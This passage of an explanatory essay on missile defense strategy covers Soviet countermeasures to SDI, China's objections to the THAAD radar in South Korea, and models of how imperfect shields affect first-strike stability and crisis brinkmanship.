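On the same day, the Politburo told the military and the arms industry to speed up work on countermeasures, especially against the space-based parts of an American defense. This began a coordinated asymmetric response, which means finding cheaper ways to defeat an opponent's system instead of copying it. Officials presented two programs in July 1987, and the leadership approved them soon afterwards. Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") would help missiles get through a defense, and Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R") would attack the defense's satellites.

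A missile is easiest to find in the first few minutes of flight, while its engines are burning, and destroying it then destroys all its warheads. Soviet designers planned engines that would burn out sooner, so that a laser in orbit would have less time to aim and fire. A heat-absorbing coating would protect the missile's body, and spinning the missile would stop the beam from heating one spot. Later in flight, decoys would hide the real warheads. Some warheads would maneuver, and others would glide through the atmosphere instead of following a predictable arc through space.

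The designers also studied a "modular missile". An ordinary missile drops its first stage and continues on a single second stage. The modular version of the R-36M2, the largest Soviet missile, would release eight second stages, and a modified RT-23UTTH would release between five and ten. A defender trying to destroy one missile early in its flight would then have to find several. MIRVs had caused the same problem for interceptors near the target, and this design would cause it much sooner after launch. The designers estimated that the missiles could still carry nearly as much.

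To help missiles survive a first strike, designers also considered moving them among many shelters, strengthening silos, or placing silos so close together that a short-range defense could cover them. If more missiles survived, the shield would have to stop something closer to a full attack.

Kontseptsiya-R relied on the fact that a defense in orbit can itself be attacked. It included Kontakt and IS-MU, the latter an improved version of an existing ground-launched anti-satellite weapon. Its planners also wanted Moscow's interceptors to be able to hit satellites in low orbits.

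| Project | Purpose | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Albatros | Warhead that would glide past missile defenses | Two test flights in 1990, after its missile had lost approval |
| Naryad-V | Ground-launched interceptor for satellites in low and high orbits | One suborbital test in November 1990 |
| IS-MU | Ground-launched anti-satellite weapon | Entered service in April 1991, retired in August 1993 |
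| Kontakt | Anti-satellite rocket launched from a fighter | No flight tests of the interceptor |
| Kamin | Mines in orbit | Still active in 1990, probably ended soon after |
| Modular missile | Several second stages on one missile | Detailed study only |

The Soviet Union never deployed the missile countermeasures or the new silo layouts in Protivodeystviye. Podvig describes them as contingency plans, for use only if arms reduction talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. They were not urgent, because a full American defense was decades away. The Soviet Union had also been modernizing its missile forces since around 1983, and the next generation of missiles, which could incorporate the new features, was not due until the mid-1990s. Some of the work continued after the Soviet Union collapsed and led to later Russian weapons.

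Soviet estimates put the cost of Kontseptsiya-R at about 5 percent of D-20's and less than 1 percent of SK-1000's. In an earlier article, Podvig (2013) claimed more broadly that countermeasures would have cost at most 5 percent as much as the Soviet version of SDI. The estimates for Kontseptsiya-R do not establish this, because they leave out the changes to missiles. The comparison with SK-1000 may also understate Kontseptsiya-R's relative cost, because SK-1000 had come to include a space shuttle and a space station. These comparisons are all between Soviet programs, so they do not show how much the United States would have had to spend to overcome the countermeasures, but they do explain why a Soviet leader would have preferred defeating SDI to copying it.

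### How the alarm faded

In December 1987 Gorbachev came to Washington to sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles but did not limit SDI. When Reagan said at the summit that the United States intended to deploy the system, Gorbachev told him to go ahead. Westwick quotes him as adding, "I think you're wasting money. I don't think it will work."

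Podvig's explanation is that the Soviet leadership now had a detailed set of countermeasures that its own industry could build with mostly proven technology, so it could reduce its forces without first getting the United States to promise restraint. The American program had not become less ambitious. Two days after Reykjavik, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, White House staff were still calling SDI "our best hope of a safer world". If Podvig is right, a rival can stop treating a shield as urgent once it is confident it can still retaliate, even if the shield's owner has made no concession.

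The timing supports this only in part. Gorbachev separated the INF talks from SDI early in 1987, several months before the leadership approved the countermeasures. One of the papers Holloway presents, written before Reykjavik, had already proposed telling the Americans that the two sides could reach a deal on medium-range missiles separately from space weapons. After the summit the Politburo insisted on negotiating everything as one package, but some Soviet officials soon became more flexible. *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1986) noted that Roald Sagdeev, the head of the Soviet Space Research Institute, had suggested allowing some tests in orbit because scientists regard manned space stations as laboratories.

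The Soviets could have gained confidence in the countermeasures before formally approving them, since some of the projects dated from 1984 and a memorandum of January 1987 described many of the plans. Others credit the change in policy to the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had just returned from internal exile. In February 1987 he told a forum in Moscow, with Gorbachev present, that it was a mistake to make arms cuts depend on limits to SDI. Westwick doubts that one man could have changed Soviet policy so abruptly.

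Westwick also thinks Soviet policy changed less than it seemed to. Podvig says Moscow had effectively dropped the issue by the Washington summit, but Westwick points out that it continued to link SDI to START, the talks on long-range weapons, until 1989. In May 1988 Gorbachev still objected that SDI could lead to weapons able to hit targets on Earth. By the time Moscow gave up the link, the United States had reduced its commitment to SDI and turned from beam weapons to small rocket interceptors, which could not attack the ground. Moscow's earlier retreat over INF had come without any change in the American program.

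### Did SDI help end the Cold War?

Some Americans believe that SDI forced Moscow to make peace by threatening it with a technological race it could not win. Others argue that SDI prolonged the Cold War by obstructing negotiations. In *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War*, Lazzari (2008) considers both views and favors a third, that SDI helped to end the conflict but was a secondary factor. He opens with a remark by Genrikh Trofimenko, a Russian specialist in international politics, that 99 percent of Russians credit Reagan's insistence on SDI for the American victory. Even if Trofimenko was right about Russian opinion, that opinion is limited evidence of why Soviet leaders acted, because most Russians had no access to the Politburo's deliberations.

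The best evidence for the pressure argument comes from Gorbachev. Shortly before Reykjavik he told the Politburo that if it refused to compromise, the Soviet Union would be drawn into "an arms race that is beyond our strength" and would lose. This warning is hard to reconcile with Podvig's 2013 article, which puts the cost of the arms race very far down the leadership's list of concerns at the time. After the summit Gorbachev again said the main benefit of an agreement would have been better conditions for economic development.

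SDI does not appear to have been straining the Soviet economy at the time, despite the fear of a future race. Most of the expensive projects in the Soviet response, including Energiya and Moscow's missile defense, had started before Reagan's speech. Most of the others never got beyond research on paper. Podvig found that the efficiency of military spending did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988, after the main decisions about SDI. At the meeting after Reykjavik, Gorbachev said that defense funding should stay as it was. Soviet military budgets are too unreliable to settle the matter, so Podvig judged the effort mostly by what the industry tested and deployed, which was not much.

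The Soviet return to negotiations is also hard to explain as a result of pressure from SDI. Soviet diplomats walked out of arms talks in late 1983, when American missiles began to arrive in Europe, and agreed a year later to resume them. Supporters of SDI have credited the program with this because Moscow insisted on discussing space weapons. Podvig found no sign that Soviet military or industrial planners had specifically assessed SDI's potential effect before about 1985. Soviet positions had hardly changed since 1983, whereas the United States had agreed to put space weapons on the agenda.

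At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered large cuts in nuclear arms on the condition that the United States limit SDI. Podvig argues that he wanted the cuts anyway. In January 1986, as the National Security Archive recounts, Gorbachev had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons altogether. His defense industry told him that he could not reduce Soviet forces while SDI was unrestricted, so an American promise to limit it would have helped him overcome opposition at home. When Reagan refused, Gorbachev withdrew the offer. A year later he signed the INF Treaty without any limits on SDI, which suggests that stopping SDI was not his main reason for giving up missiles.

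The prospect of competing with SDI probably gave Gorbachev another reason to want an agreement, as Lazzari argues, but it is much harder to show that he would have behaved differently without SDI. The program also strengthened the Soviet officials who opposed him by giving them a threat to point to and projects to fund. Podvig thinks that if the talks had failed, the Soviet Union would have deployed anti-satellite weapons and more advanced missiles, and the nuclear balance would have become less stable whether or not SDI ever worked.

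## Why did China treat THAAD in South Korea as a threat to its deterrent?

China had a much smaller nuclear force than the Soviet Union, which had thousands of warheads to overwhelm an American shield. In July 2016, the United States and South Korea announced that they would deploy a Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) battery in South Korea against North Korean missiles. China objected fiercely, even though THAAD could not shoot down missiles flying from China to the United States. Its foreign ministry condemned the decision the day after the announcement. According to *Rockets' Red Glare* (Watts, 2018), the state newspaper *China Daily* compared the decision's effects to those of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

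### What the interceptors can reach

A THAAD battery consists of a radar, a fire control unit and six launchers with eight interceptors each, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *U.S. moves THAAD missiles from South Korea to Mideast* (2026). The interceptors are designed to intercept short- to intermediate-range missiles in the last part of their flight. They carry no explosive warhead and destroy a missile by hitting it. They work at altitudes of about 40 to 150 kilometers and have an estimated range of 200 kilometers.

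A Chinese missile bound for America flies far above the altitude THAAD interceptors can reach and comes down on another continent. The Diplomat's *THAAD and China's Nuclear Second-Strike Capability* therefore dismisses the idea that China feared the interceptors, since they could stop Chinese missiles only if China fired them at South Korea. Watts quotes Wu Riqiang, a former missile designer who teaches at Renmin University in Beijing, as saying: "China is not concerned with THAAD interceptors. China is concerned with THAAD radar."

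THAAD's radar, the AN/TPY-2, has two modes. In terminal mode, it tracks incoming missiles and guides the battery's own interceptors. In forward-based mode, it detects missiles soon after launch and sends its data to the rest of the American missile defense system, including interceptors in Alaska that can engage long-range missiles. The two modes reportedly use the same hardware with different software, and Watts cites reports that switching may take no more than eight hours.

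*China Daily* reported that South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye, promised the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, that the radar would stay in terminal mode. Wang Junsheng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called this "hogwash", arguing that the system could easily be upgraded. The Strategist's *The AN/TPY-2 radar and second-strike guarantees* (2017) notes that the battery's interceptors would be largely useless while its radar was in forward-based mode. The United States would have to leave part of South Korea's defense idle to use the radar against China. That would be a serious drawback during a war with North Korea, but a much smaller one in a war over something else.

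### How a radar in Korea could help interceptors in Alaska

Wu set out the Chinese technical argument in *South Korea's THAAD*, a 2016 commentary for RSIS, a Singapore research school. Once a long-range missile's engines stop, it releases its warhead and any decoys, which coast through space together. Without air resistance, a light decoy travels as fast as a heavy warhead, so a defender who cannot tell them apart has to shoot at both. Wu calls distinguishing them the most challenging task in missile defense. A radar close enough to watch the release might be able to identify the warhead.

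Early tracking also lets the defender launch interceptors sooner, which can leave time to check whether the first shot hit and fire again only if it missed. With less time, the defender has to fire several interceptors at once and will waste some of them. Wu thought the radar could help even when it could not see the warhead, because the missile's upper stage is a bigger target and flies alongside the warhead at a similar speed. In peacetime, the radar could track Chinese tests of submarine-launched missiles over the Bohai Gulf and record the warheads' radar signatures.

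Wu did not think turning the radar toward North Korea would solve the problem. The radar would no longer see those tests or missiles launched from submarines in the South China Sea, but it would still detect the others, only a little later. Li Bin, another Chinese specialist, argued that a radar watching North Korea from the south would be in a special position to see the backs of Chinese warheads as they flew over northeastern China, which might make them easier to tell apart from decoys.

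All this matters much more to a country with few missiles. Watts put China's force at 75 to 100 nuclear-armed intercontinental missiles, against more than 400 American ones on land and up to 230 more on submarines. China's declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, so its force is useful only if it can survive an attack. Wu noted that China was generally believed to store its warheads apart from its missiles, and he expected very few, if any, to be available after a surprise American strike. The argument about ragged retaliation applies here too, though the concern is a radar rather than the shield. The United States had 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, so if ten Chinese missiles survived, it could fire four interceptors at each.

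Wu's conclusion was more moderate than the official rhetoric. He judged the effect on China's deterrent "serious but limited" and wrote that the radar would undermine the deterrent without neutralizing it.

### How far the radar can see

The argument depends on how far away THAAD's radar can detect a warhead. Wu used 1,500 kilometers, a figure from a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, and described it as China's worst case. At that range, the radar could detect most Chinese missiles aimed at the continental United States, but not those launched from western China at the central and western United States.

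Sankaran and Fearey (2017), in *Missile defense and strategic stability*, worked out the range from the standard radar equation. Leaving out the terms that stay fixed for a given radar, it is

R ∝ (P × t × σ / S)^(1/4)

where R is the maximum range, P the average power, t the time the radar spends looking at the target, σ the target's radar cross-section (a measure of how strongly it reflects) and S the strength of signal needed relative to the noise. Because of the fourth root, doubling the range takes sixteen times the power, or a target that reflects sixteen times as strongly.

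They mostly chose values that favored the radar. They assumed a power of 81,000 watts, although other sources use 76,000, and that the radar was given the warhead's approximate position, so it did not have to search the sky. For a warhead with a radar cross-section of 0.01 square meters, they got a range of about 800 kilometers if the radar observed it for a tenth of a second. In what they considered a more realistic case, with an observation about a quarter as long, the range fell to about 600 kilometers.

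These figures are for tracking an object at the lowest signal strength they considered. They thought telling a warhead from a decoy would probably take a signal near the top of their range, up to five times as strong. Needing a signal five times as strong cuts 800 kilometers to about 535, according to the equation. Two American scientists, George Lewis and Theodore Postol, had earlier found a similar gap between detecting a warhead and identifying it.

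| Estimate | What the radar is doing | Range (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Sankaran and Fearey, realistic case | Tracking a warhead | 600 |
| Sankaran and Fearey, favorable case | Tracking a warhead | 800 |
| Lewis and Postol | Telling warheads from decoys | 580 |
| Lewis and Postol | Detecting a warhead | 870 |
| National Academy of Sciences, used by Wu | Detecting a warhead | 1,500 |
| Wu's upper figure | Detecting a missile's upper stage | 3,000 |

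Sankaran and Fearey then drew an 800-kilometer circle around Pyeongtaek, near Seoul, and compared it with the paths of missiles from known Chinese bases to the United States. Nearly all the paths lay outside the circle. One crossed it briefly, and China could avoid this by firing the missile on a steeper trajectory. They concluded that the radar would pose no threat to China's deterrent.

The battery went instead to Seongju, in the country's southeast. This probably helps their case, since it puts the radar farther from missiles flying north over northeastern China. A more serious problem is that they modeled only objects with radar cross-sections of up to 0.025 square meters. That range suits warheads and decoys but not the upper stage, which Wu also worried about. By the same equation, an object that reflects a hundred times as strongly as their warhead would be visible about three times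 as far away, at roughly 2,500 kilometers. Their calculation is good evidence against the claim that the radar could observe Chinese warheads separating from their decoys, but it does not rule out that the radar could provide a rough early track.

### Physics and forecasts

Some of this disagreement is about physics. Seen from the same angle, a warhead 1,500 kilometers away returns an echo about one-twelfth as strong as it would at 800. The radar could make up part of the difference by using more power or observing the warhead for longer. A better angle would also help, because a cone reflects more from the side than from the front. People with access to the radar's test data could presumably determine how much of the difference these factors would make up.

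The two sides also disagree about what one more radar would add. Sankaran and Fearey note that American satellites can already use engine heat to track missiles launched anywhere in the world, so the radar could add much only after the engines burn out. Watts doubts that a third AN/TPY-2 would add much to the sensors already available, which included two AN/TPY-2s in Japan, radars on ships and a large radar on a floating platform. The Diplomat takes the Chinese worry more seriously, arguing that three radars viewing a missile from different places might give the interceptors in Alaska a better chance of hitting it.

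Measuring the radar could not show what the United States would build later. Wu wrote that China was "not worried about current missile defence architecture, but the unpredictable future of missile defence". He expected the American system to expand, limited only by technology and budgets. American officials replied that their interceptors were meant for North Korea and Iran and were too few to cope with a large Chinese attack. Watts adds that the interceptors had done poorly in tests, and that even the 20 more that President Donald Trump and some members of Congress wanted would leave the force small. Wu, however, was worried about a smaller Chinese retaliation, using the few missiles that might be left after an American attack.

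The test record gave Chinese planners some grounds for their forecast. The Strategist describes a December 2008 test in which an AN/TPY-2 in Juneau, Alaska, served as the forward radar for intercepting a longer-range missile. In 2013 the Pentagon's testing office reported that another test had shown the radar could support a potential new capability against intercontinental missiles. The manufacturer was also fitting better components that would extend the radar's range. The Strategist accepts that China has a case, but argues that China isn't entitled to a guaranteed second-strike capability. It says securing one is China's job, and the United States need not hold back to help. An American official could accept that argument and still expect China to build more missiles in response, as Wu predicted.

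### Was the nuclear argument a pretext?

Many analysts suspect that China cared more about America's alliances. Watts thinks China's main worry was most likely that THAAD would bind South Korea more closely to the United States and draw it into cooperation with Japan. Missile defense requires close cooperation because incoming missiles move so fast that allies have to share radar data and agree beforehand on who will fire. When Japan began to cooperate with the United States on missile defense, it changed its law to let the prime minister authorize interceptions in advance, and moved its air defense headquarters to an American base.

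China could see signs of the same thing in South Korea. American, Japanese and South Korean ships practiced tracking missiles together in June 2016. That November, South Korea and Japan signed an agreement to share military information, four years after public opposition in South Korea had stopped an earlier one. South Korea's defense minister insisted that THAAD would not share information with the American regional missile defense system, but the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, wrote that South Korea would have to open its air defense and early-warning information to the United States and Japan.

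The nuclear explanation doesn't easily account for China's milder response to the two radars in Japan. China complained in 2013 that they would harm strategic stability, but it did not punish Japan as it later punished South Korea. One possible reason is that the site in South Korea gave a better view. Another is that China thought it could change South Korea's mind. Xi had asked Park in July 2014 to reject THAAD, two years before the decision, and some analysts think China saw South Korea as the weakest link among America's allies in the region. China also turned down American offers of technical talks, which is surprising if its main concern was the radar's range. The refusal makes more sense if China distrusted any answer the Americans might give, or was mostly worried about what they would build next.

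Chinese commentators also argued that THAAD did so little for South Korea that it must have another purpose. They were right that its protection is limited. Kim and Park note in *Deterrence under Nuclear Asymmetry* that the battery can't reach Seoul, a city of 10 million people, and that North Korea could defeat the system fairly cheaply with decoys, with warheads that tumble or spiral, or by firing more missiles than it has interceptors. But the battery does cover major American bases and South Korea's military headquarters. It was also a plausible response to a March 2014 test in which a North Korean missile flew unusually high and came down too fast for existing defenses to handle easily.

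Some Chinese writers claimed that THAAD would also start an arms race on the peninsula. Watts considers this insincere, because a system that barely defends South Korea should give North Korea little reason to respond. He thinks the worry about China's own deterrent was more genuine, though exaggerated. That seems right, since China had objected to American missile defenses long before THAAD, and a Chinese military text quoted by Sankaran and Fearey describes them as having "increasingly serious effects" on China's ability to retaliate. China may also have feared losing influence over South Korea, and keeping THAAD out would have helped with both concerns.

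### Pressure on South Korea

China directed most of its pressure at South Korea, which was hosting the radar, rather than at the United States, which owned it. South Korea was vulnerable to this pressure because its trade with China came to about $235 billion in 2014, over a fifth of its total and more than its trade with the United States and Japan combined. China cut back tourism to South Korea, and the number of Chinese visitors fell from about 8 million in 2016 to about 4 million in 2017. It also shut many South Korean entertainers out of its market. Chinese authorities cited fire safety when they closed most of the supermarkets in China run by Lotte, the South Korean company that had given up a golf course for the THAAD site.

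China also applied military and diplomatic pressure. In September 2016 it held a naval exercise with more than 100 vessels near the peninsula, and it opposed United Nations statements against North Korean missile tests unless they also criticized THAAD.

None of this stopped the deployment. The first parts arrived in March 2017, and the battery was operational within two months. Moon Jae-in, who had campaigned against it, became president that spring and delayed the last four launchers for an environmental review, but he left the radar and the first two launchers in place.

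On 30 October 2017, South Korea's foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, told parliament that her government was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join an American missile defense network and would not let its security cooperation with the United States and Japan become a military alliance. South Korea presented these as existing positions rather than new promises. The next day, China and South Korea announced that they would return their relations to normal. China settled for these terms with the radar still in place, which suggests that it mainly wanted to prevent another battery and a closer alliance, though it may also have concluded that it could not get the radar removed and that the dispute was doing it too much harm.

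### The dispute in 2026

In March 2026, during its war with Iran, the United States removed some interceptors from Seongju. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said his government had objected but could not fully enforce its position. Asked about the move, China's foreign ministry said its opposition to THAAD in South Korea had not changed, according to Xinhua's *China's opposition to deployment of U.S. THAAD system in ROK remains unchanged* (2026). The Korea Times' *All 6 THAAD launchers return to Seongju from Osan* (2026) reported that the launchers had gone to an air base near Seoul and that all six were back by June.

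China's more recent complaints have been about the alliance. In November its ambassador in Seoul, Dai Bing, objected to American plans to "modernize" the alliance and use the forces in South Korea more flexibly, which he thought implied targeting China. *Chinese envoy warns US-Korea alliance shouldn't become 'tool' against China* (The Korea Times, 2026) connects his objection to a remark by General Xavier Brunson, the American commander in South Korea, who had described the country as a dagger in the heart of Asia as seen from China's east coast. *USFK chief names China, Russia in defense planning* (Hwang, 2026) reports that in December Brunson said the two allies had set up a cell to work out how to keep other countries, "namely China and Russia", out of a war in Korea, and that they had not been doing such things two years earlier. His remarks make China's worry about the alliance harder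 to dismiss, though they cannot show what it feared in 2016.

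## When does an imperfect defense make a first strike more tempting?

China objected to a radar that could help the United States stop a few dozen missiles at most. That help would matter only if an American attack had already destroyed nearly all of China's missiles. The value of an imperfect defense depends heavily on how many missiles it has to stop.

### The same shield against 300 warheads and 30

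State B has 300 warheads. State A has a shield that can engage 30 of them and destroys 80 percent of those, or 24. If B launches all its warheads in a first strike, 276 arrive. The shield reduces the attack by 8 percent, and A is still devastated.

Now suppose that A strikes first and destroys 90 percent of B's force, and B launches its remaining 30 warheads. Without a shield, all 30 would arrive. With the same shield as before, A can engage every one of them, and on average only 6 get through, a reduction of 80 percent.

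Striking first spares A 270 warheads with the shield (276 minus 6) or without it (300 minus 30). The shield still makes a first strike more tempting, because the first few warheads to arrive do far more damage than the last few, which fall on a country already destroyed. Suppose each warhead destroys 2 percent of whatever is still standing. Without the shield, A loses 99.8 percent of what it has if B strikes first and 45 percent if A does. With the shield, A loses 99.6 percent or 11 percent. Striking first therefore saves about 54 percent of the country without the shield and 88 percent with it. The 2 percent is arbitrary, but the shield increases the advantage of striking first under any rule in which each further warhead adds less damage than the one before.

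Even so, six nuclear explosions would probably be the worst disaster in A's history, and A could avoid them by leaving B alone. Striking first becomes more tempting when A's leaders believe that B is about to attack, because they then compare 6 warheads with 276 instead of with none.

### What B can do about it

To get 30 warheads through again after A's first strike, B needs 54 to survive, since the shield will stop 24. B could move 27 warheads from silos to submarines that A cannot find. Those 27 would survive, along with about 27 of the 273 still on land.

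B could also add decoys. If each of the 30 surviving warheads travels with nine convincing decoys, A sees 300 objects and can engage only 30. On average, three of the objects A engages will be warheads, and A will destroy two or three of them.

If B relies on building more warheads, it needs many more. Glaser and Fetter (2001), in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, give a formula for the number of warheads that offset one interceptor:

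p / f

where p is the chance that the interceptor destroys a warhead and f is the fraction of the other side's warheads that survive a first strike and can still be launched. In the example, 0.8 divided by 0.1 is 8, so B needs 240 more warheads to offset 30 interceptors. This assumes that A can still destroy 90 percent of the larger force, which is reasonable if B puts the extra warheads on its existing missiles and so gives A no new targets to hit.

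| B's response | Warheads that arrive if B strikes first | Warheads that arrive if A strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| A has no shield | 300 | 30 |
| A has a shield, B does nothing | 276 | 6 |
| B moves 27 warheads to submarines | 276 | 30 |
| B adds nine decoys per warhead | 298 | 28 |
| B builds 240 more warheads | 516 | 30 |

Decoys are probably the cheapest of these. They can be as simple as balloons, and B can put the warhead inside a balloon too, so that it looks like the decoys. Glaser and Fetter thought that any country able to build a long-range missile and a nuclear warhead could do this, though they acknowledged that this was controversial. But decoys work only as long as A's sensors cannot distinguish them from the warhead, and B may never find out whether the sensors can. Submarines cost more but do not require B to guess how good A's sensors are.

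The extra warheads let B do more damage in a first strike than it could have done before A built the shield, but decoys and submarines do not. B could now land 516 warheads on A and, if they are accurate, aim some of them at A's missiles. A's planners could not know whether B had built the extra warheads to get past the shield or to attack.

At almost no cost, B can also plan to launch its missiles as soon as its radars indicate an attack, before A's warheads land. This restores B's ability to retaliate, but a false alarm could then start a war. In 1995, a Norwegian scientific rocket set off a Russian warning of a possible attack, which activated President Boris Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase" for the first time. Russian officials recognized the error in time. Glaser and Fetter expected Russia to keep more missiles ready for quick launch if the United States built even a limited shield.

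### What American analysts expected of Soviet defenses

The example also fits the 1983 American intelligence estimate that Podvig quotes, which covered the years to 1993. If the Soviet Union is State A, the example shows why the analysts expected Moscow to put little trust in its defenses against a full American attack, where the cut is 8 percent, but to value them against a weakened one, where the cut is 80 percent.

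The estimate shows that American analysts took the argument seriously when the defense was Soviet. It is an American inference about Soviet thinking, so it cannot show what Soviet leaders believed. It also doesn't show that they planned to strike first, since a government that feared war might value such a defense without wanting to start a war.

### Models of first-strike stability

In the 1980s, analysts at RAND and elsewhere built models that do this arithmetic for both sides with real arsenals. The models estimate each side's losses from striking first and from being struck first, then combine them into an index of how strongly a crisis would push either side to strike first. In the example, the shield reduces A's loss from striking first, as a share of its loss from waiting, from 46 percent to 11 percent, so an index of this kind would show less stability.

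Glenn Kent, a former Air Force general, led much of this work at RAND. As a brigadier general, he had spent most of a year studying every means of limiting damage from a Soviet attack, from interceptors to fallout shelters. According to his *Thinking About America's Defense*, the study found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any of these defenses with a larger attack that cost less, and this helped persuade the Pentagon to concentrate on a secure second-strike capability.

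*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found no undue instability in the forces of the time. It also found that cutting the number of weapons would do little to help and might make things worse, because the types of weapons and how they were deployed mattered more than how many there were. The same is true in the example. If B agrees to cut its force from 300 warheads to 150 but leaves it just as vulnerable, 15 survive A's strike and only 3 get past the shield.

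Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, added nationwide missile defenses to the model and concluded that they generally erode first-strike stability if either superpower deploys them in competition with the other's offensive forces. They thought some level of defense might stop accidental or unauthorized launches and attacks by smaller nuclear powers without undermining stability between the superpowers, but Phase I, the planned first stage of SDI, seemed to exceed that level.

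The conclusion about a safe level depends on the forces both sides had around 1990, and a level that is safe for one pair of countries may be far too high for another. In the example, a shield that can engage 30 warheads is harmless if 200 of B's warheads would survive a first strike, but alarming if only 30 would.

Kent and Thaler also thought that any move from relying on retaliation to relying on defenses would require both sides to keep effective bombers. A missile shield does not stop aircraft, so a country whose missiles can no longer get through may still be able to retaliate with bombers. Aircraft also became more important in the model in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Crisis stability indices for adaptive two-layer defenses*. Moderate defenses protected some missiles on the ground, but not enough for a strong retaliation, and most of the attack and the retaliation shifted to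 aircraft.

These models assume that leaders add up expected losses and choose the smaller total. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) tried to model how leaders actually reason, and warned that they might strike first out of desperation or fatalism instead of calculation. A leader in that state might overrate a shield or ignore it, and no one could tell which from an index.

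### Russia's 150 warheads

By 2001 the United States was planning a much smaller defense than SDI, with 100 to 250 interceptors, to protect against countries such as North Korea. Russia had more than 6,000 deployed warheads. Glaser and Fetter pointed out that if the United States attacked with little warning, while Russian forces were at their everyday level of readiness, perhaps 150 warheads would survive. The defense was small compared with Russia's full arsenal, but it might have had to face only about as many warheads as it had interceptors.

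At that level of vulnerability, only 2.5 percent of Russia's warheads would survive. By Glaser and Fetter's formula, an interceptor that worked 80 percent of the time would therefore offset 32 Russian warheads, and 100 interceptors would offset 3,200. Glaser and Fetter thought the two governments would struggle to agree on the interceptors' success rate and the share of warheads that would survive, so they suggested a treaty that counted one interceptor as one warhead. By their own formula, this would have compensated Russia only if its forces had become much harder to destroy. They therefore wanted the United States to make its own missiles less threatening to Russia's, for example by fitting less powerful warheads.

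Glaser and Fetter did not think the planned system would work. Interceptors that destroy a warhead by colliding with it in space had hit their targets in only 5 of 21 tests, and simple decoys would probably defeat them. Glaser and Fetter still expected the system to alarm Russia, because Russian planners would make pessimistic assumptions about their own forces and generous ones about American forces. Deploying the system would also show that the United States believed it worked, and Russia might worry that American leaders would act on that belief even if it was mistaken.

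During the Cold War, Glaser argued that even good defenses could leave the country that built them worse off. He and Fetter later made a similar argument that a full-scale American shield against Russia and China would make both countries more afraid of the United States. If the shield worked, they would think the United States could coerce them. Even if it failed, they would take the attempt as a sign of hostile intentions, because they believed deterrence already kept America safe.

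This argument includes the political harm a shield could do to relations that Glaser and Fetter hoped would improve. They said their case against seeking nuclear superiority held "under current conditions", when American relations with Russia and China were still taking shape. A government that already regards those relations as hostile has less goodwill to lose and more reason to worry about a crisis in which someone might shoot first.

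They did not think every vulnerable country would be tempted to fire first. The classic danger, in which each side fears an attack and tries to strike before the other, requires both to benefit from striking first. A small nuclear state cannot protect itself by attacking the United States because it can destroy almost none of the American nuclear forces. It would have a reason to fire early only if it valued the damage for its own sake. In the example, B is in this position if A keeps enough missiles on submarines. A has become more willing to strike, but B still gains no safety from attacking first and has better reason to protect its forces.

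### Pushing harder in a crisis

Missile defense can make nuclear war more likely even if nobody plans a first strike. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, showed this with a mathematical model of brinkmanship, an idea developed by the strategist Thomas Schelling. Neither of two nuclear states can credibly threaten to destroy itself on purpose, but each can raise the risk of events getting out of control, for example by fighting a limited war, and wait for the other to back down.

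Powell calls the greatest risk of a nuclear attack that a state will accept in order to win its resolve. For the United States, this is

R = (w + s) / (w + (1 − e)d)

where w is the value of winning, s the cost of backing down, d the cost of a nuclear attack without a shield, and e the shield's effectiveness, from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect. Suppose that winning is worth 1, backing down costs nothing and an attack costs 9. With no shield, the United States will accept a 10 percent risk of attack. With a shield that is 50 percent effective it will accept 18 percent, with one that is 80 percent effective 36 percent, and with one that is 95 percent effective 69 percent.

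In the model, the United States first decides whether to intervene against a smaller nuclear state, which then decides whether to resist. If the smaller state is clearly more determined, the United States stays out and there is no crisis. A good shield makes the United States more willing to intervene and to keep going, and makes the smaller state somewhat more likely to give way. But until the shield is very good, it also makes it harder to tell which side is more determined, so both may press on in the hope that the other will quit.

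Powell found that the risk of an attack on the United States keeps rising as the shield improves, and falls below the risk with no shield only when the shield is virtually flawless. The risk that a warhead lands on the United States also rises until the shield is very effective, then falls. The American system's reported design goal was 95 percent effectiveness against a small attack. Former defense secretary William Perry thought it might be 80 to 90 percent effective on a test range and much less effective in combat.

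The danger arises because a shielded United States enters confrontations that it would otherwise have avoided and stays in them longer, not because its leaders overestimate the shield. In the numerical example, a United States with an 80 percent effective shield accepts at most about a 7 percent chance that a warhead gets through, less than the 10 percent it would have accepted without one. Powell also found that the United States is better off on average, because it wins more often. Supporters of missile defense could fairly reply that they want a shield for this freedom to act.

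Powell's results depend on the assumptions that both states regard a nuclear attack as worse than backing down and that neither can know exactly how determined the other is. In the calculations that include a shield, the United States is 90 percent confident that its opponent will accept a risk of at least 10 percent. Powell described his numbers as suggestive and said that other reasonable assumptions were possible. In the model, moderately good defenses change each side's decisions very little, so it is a stronger warning about a shield that works fairly well than about one that hardly works.

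### The case for a leaky shield

The United States has long accepted some vulnerability on purpose. According to the think tank NIPP (2021), American officials and government reports through much of the Cold War openly described the country's vulnerability to Soviet retaliation as stabilizing. Critics of this policy think even a poor defense might discourage an attack in several ways.

An imperfect shield makes it harder to design a small attack meant to frighten a country into giving way. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a Heritage Foundation report, Peters (2026) worries that an enemy of a largely defenseless United States might think it could calibrate an attack to deter any American response. If each warhead has a 20 percent chance of getting through A's shield, B must fire 11 warheads instead of one for a 90 percent chance of hitting a single target. B knows that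 A's leaders are much less likely to see 11 incoming warheads as a limited warning.

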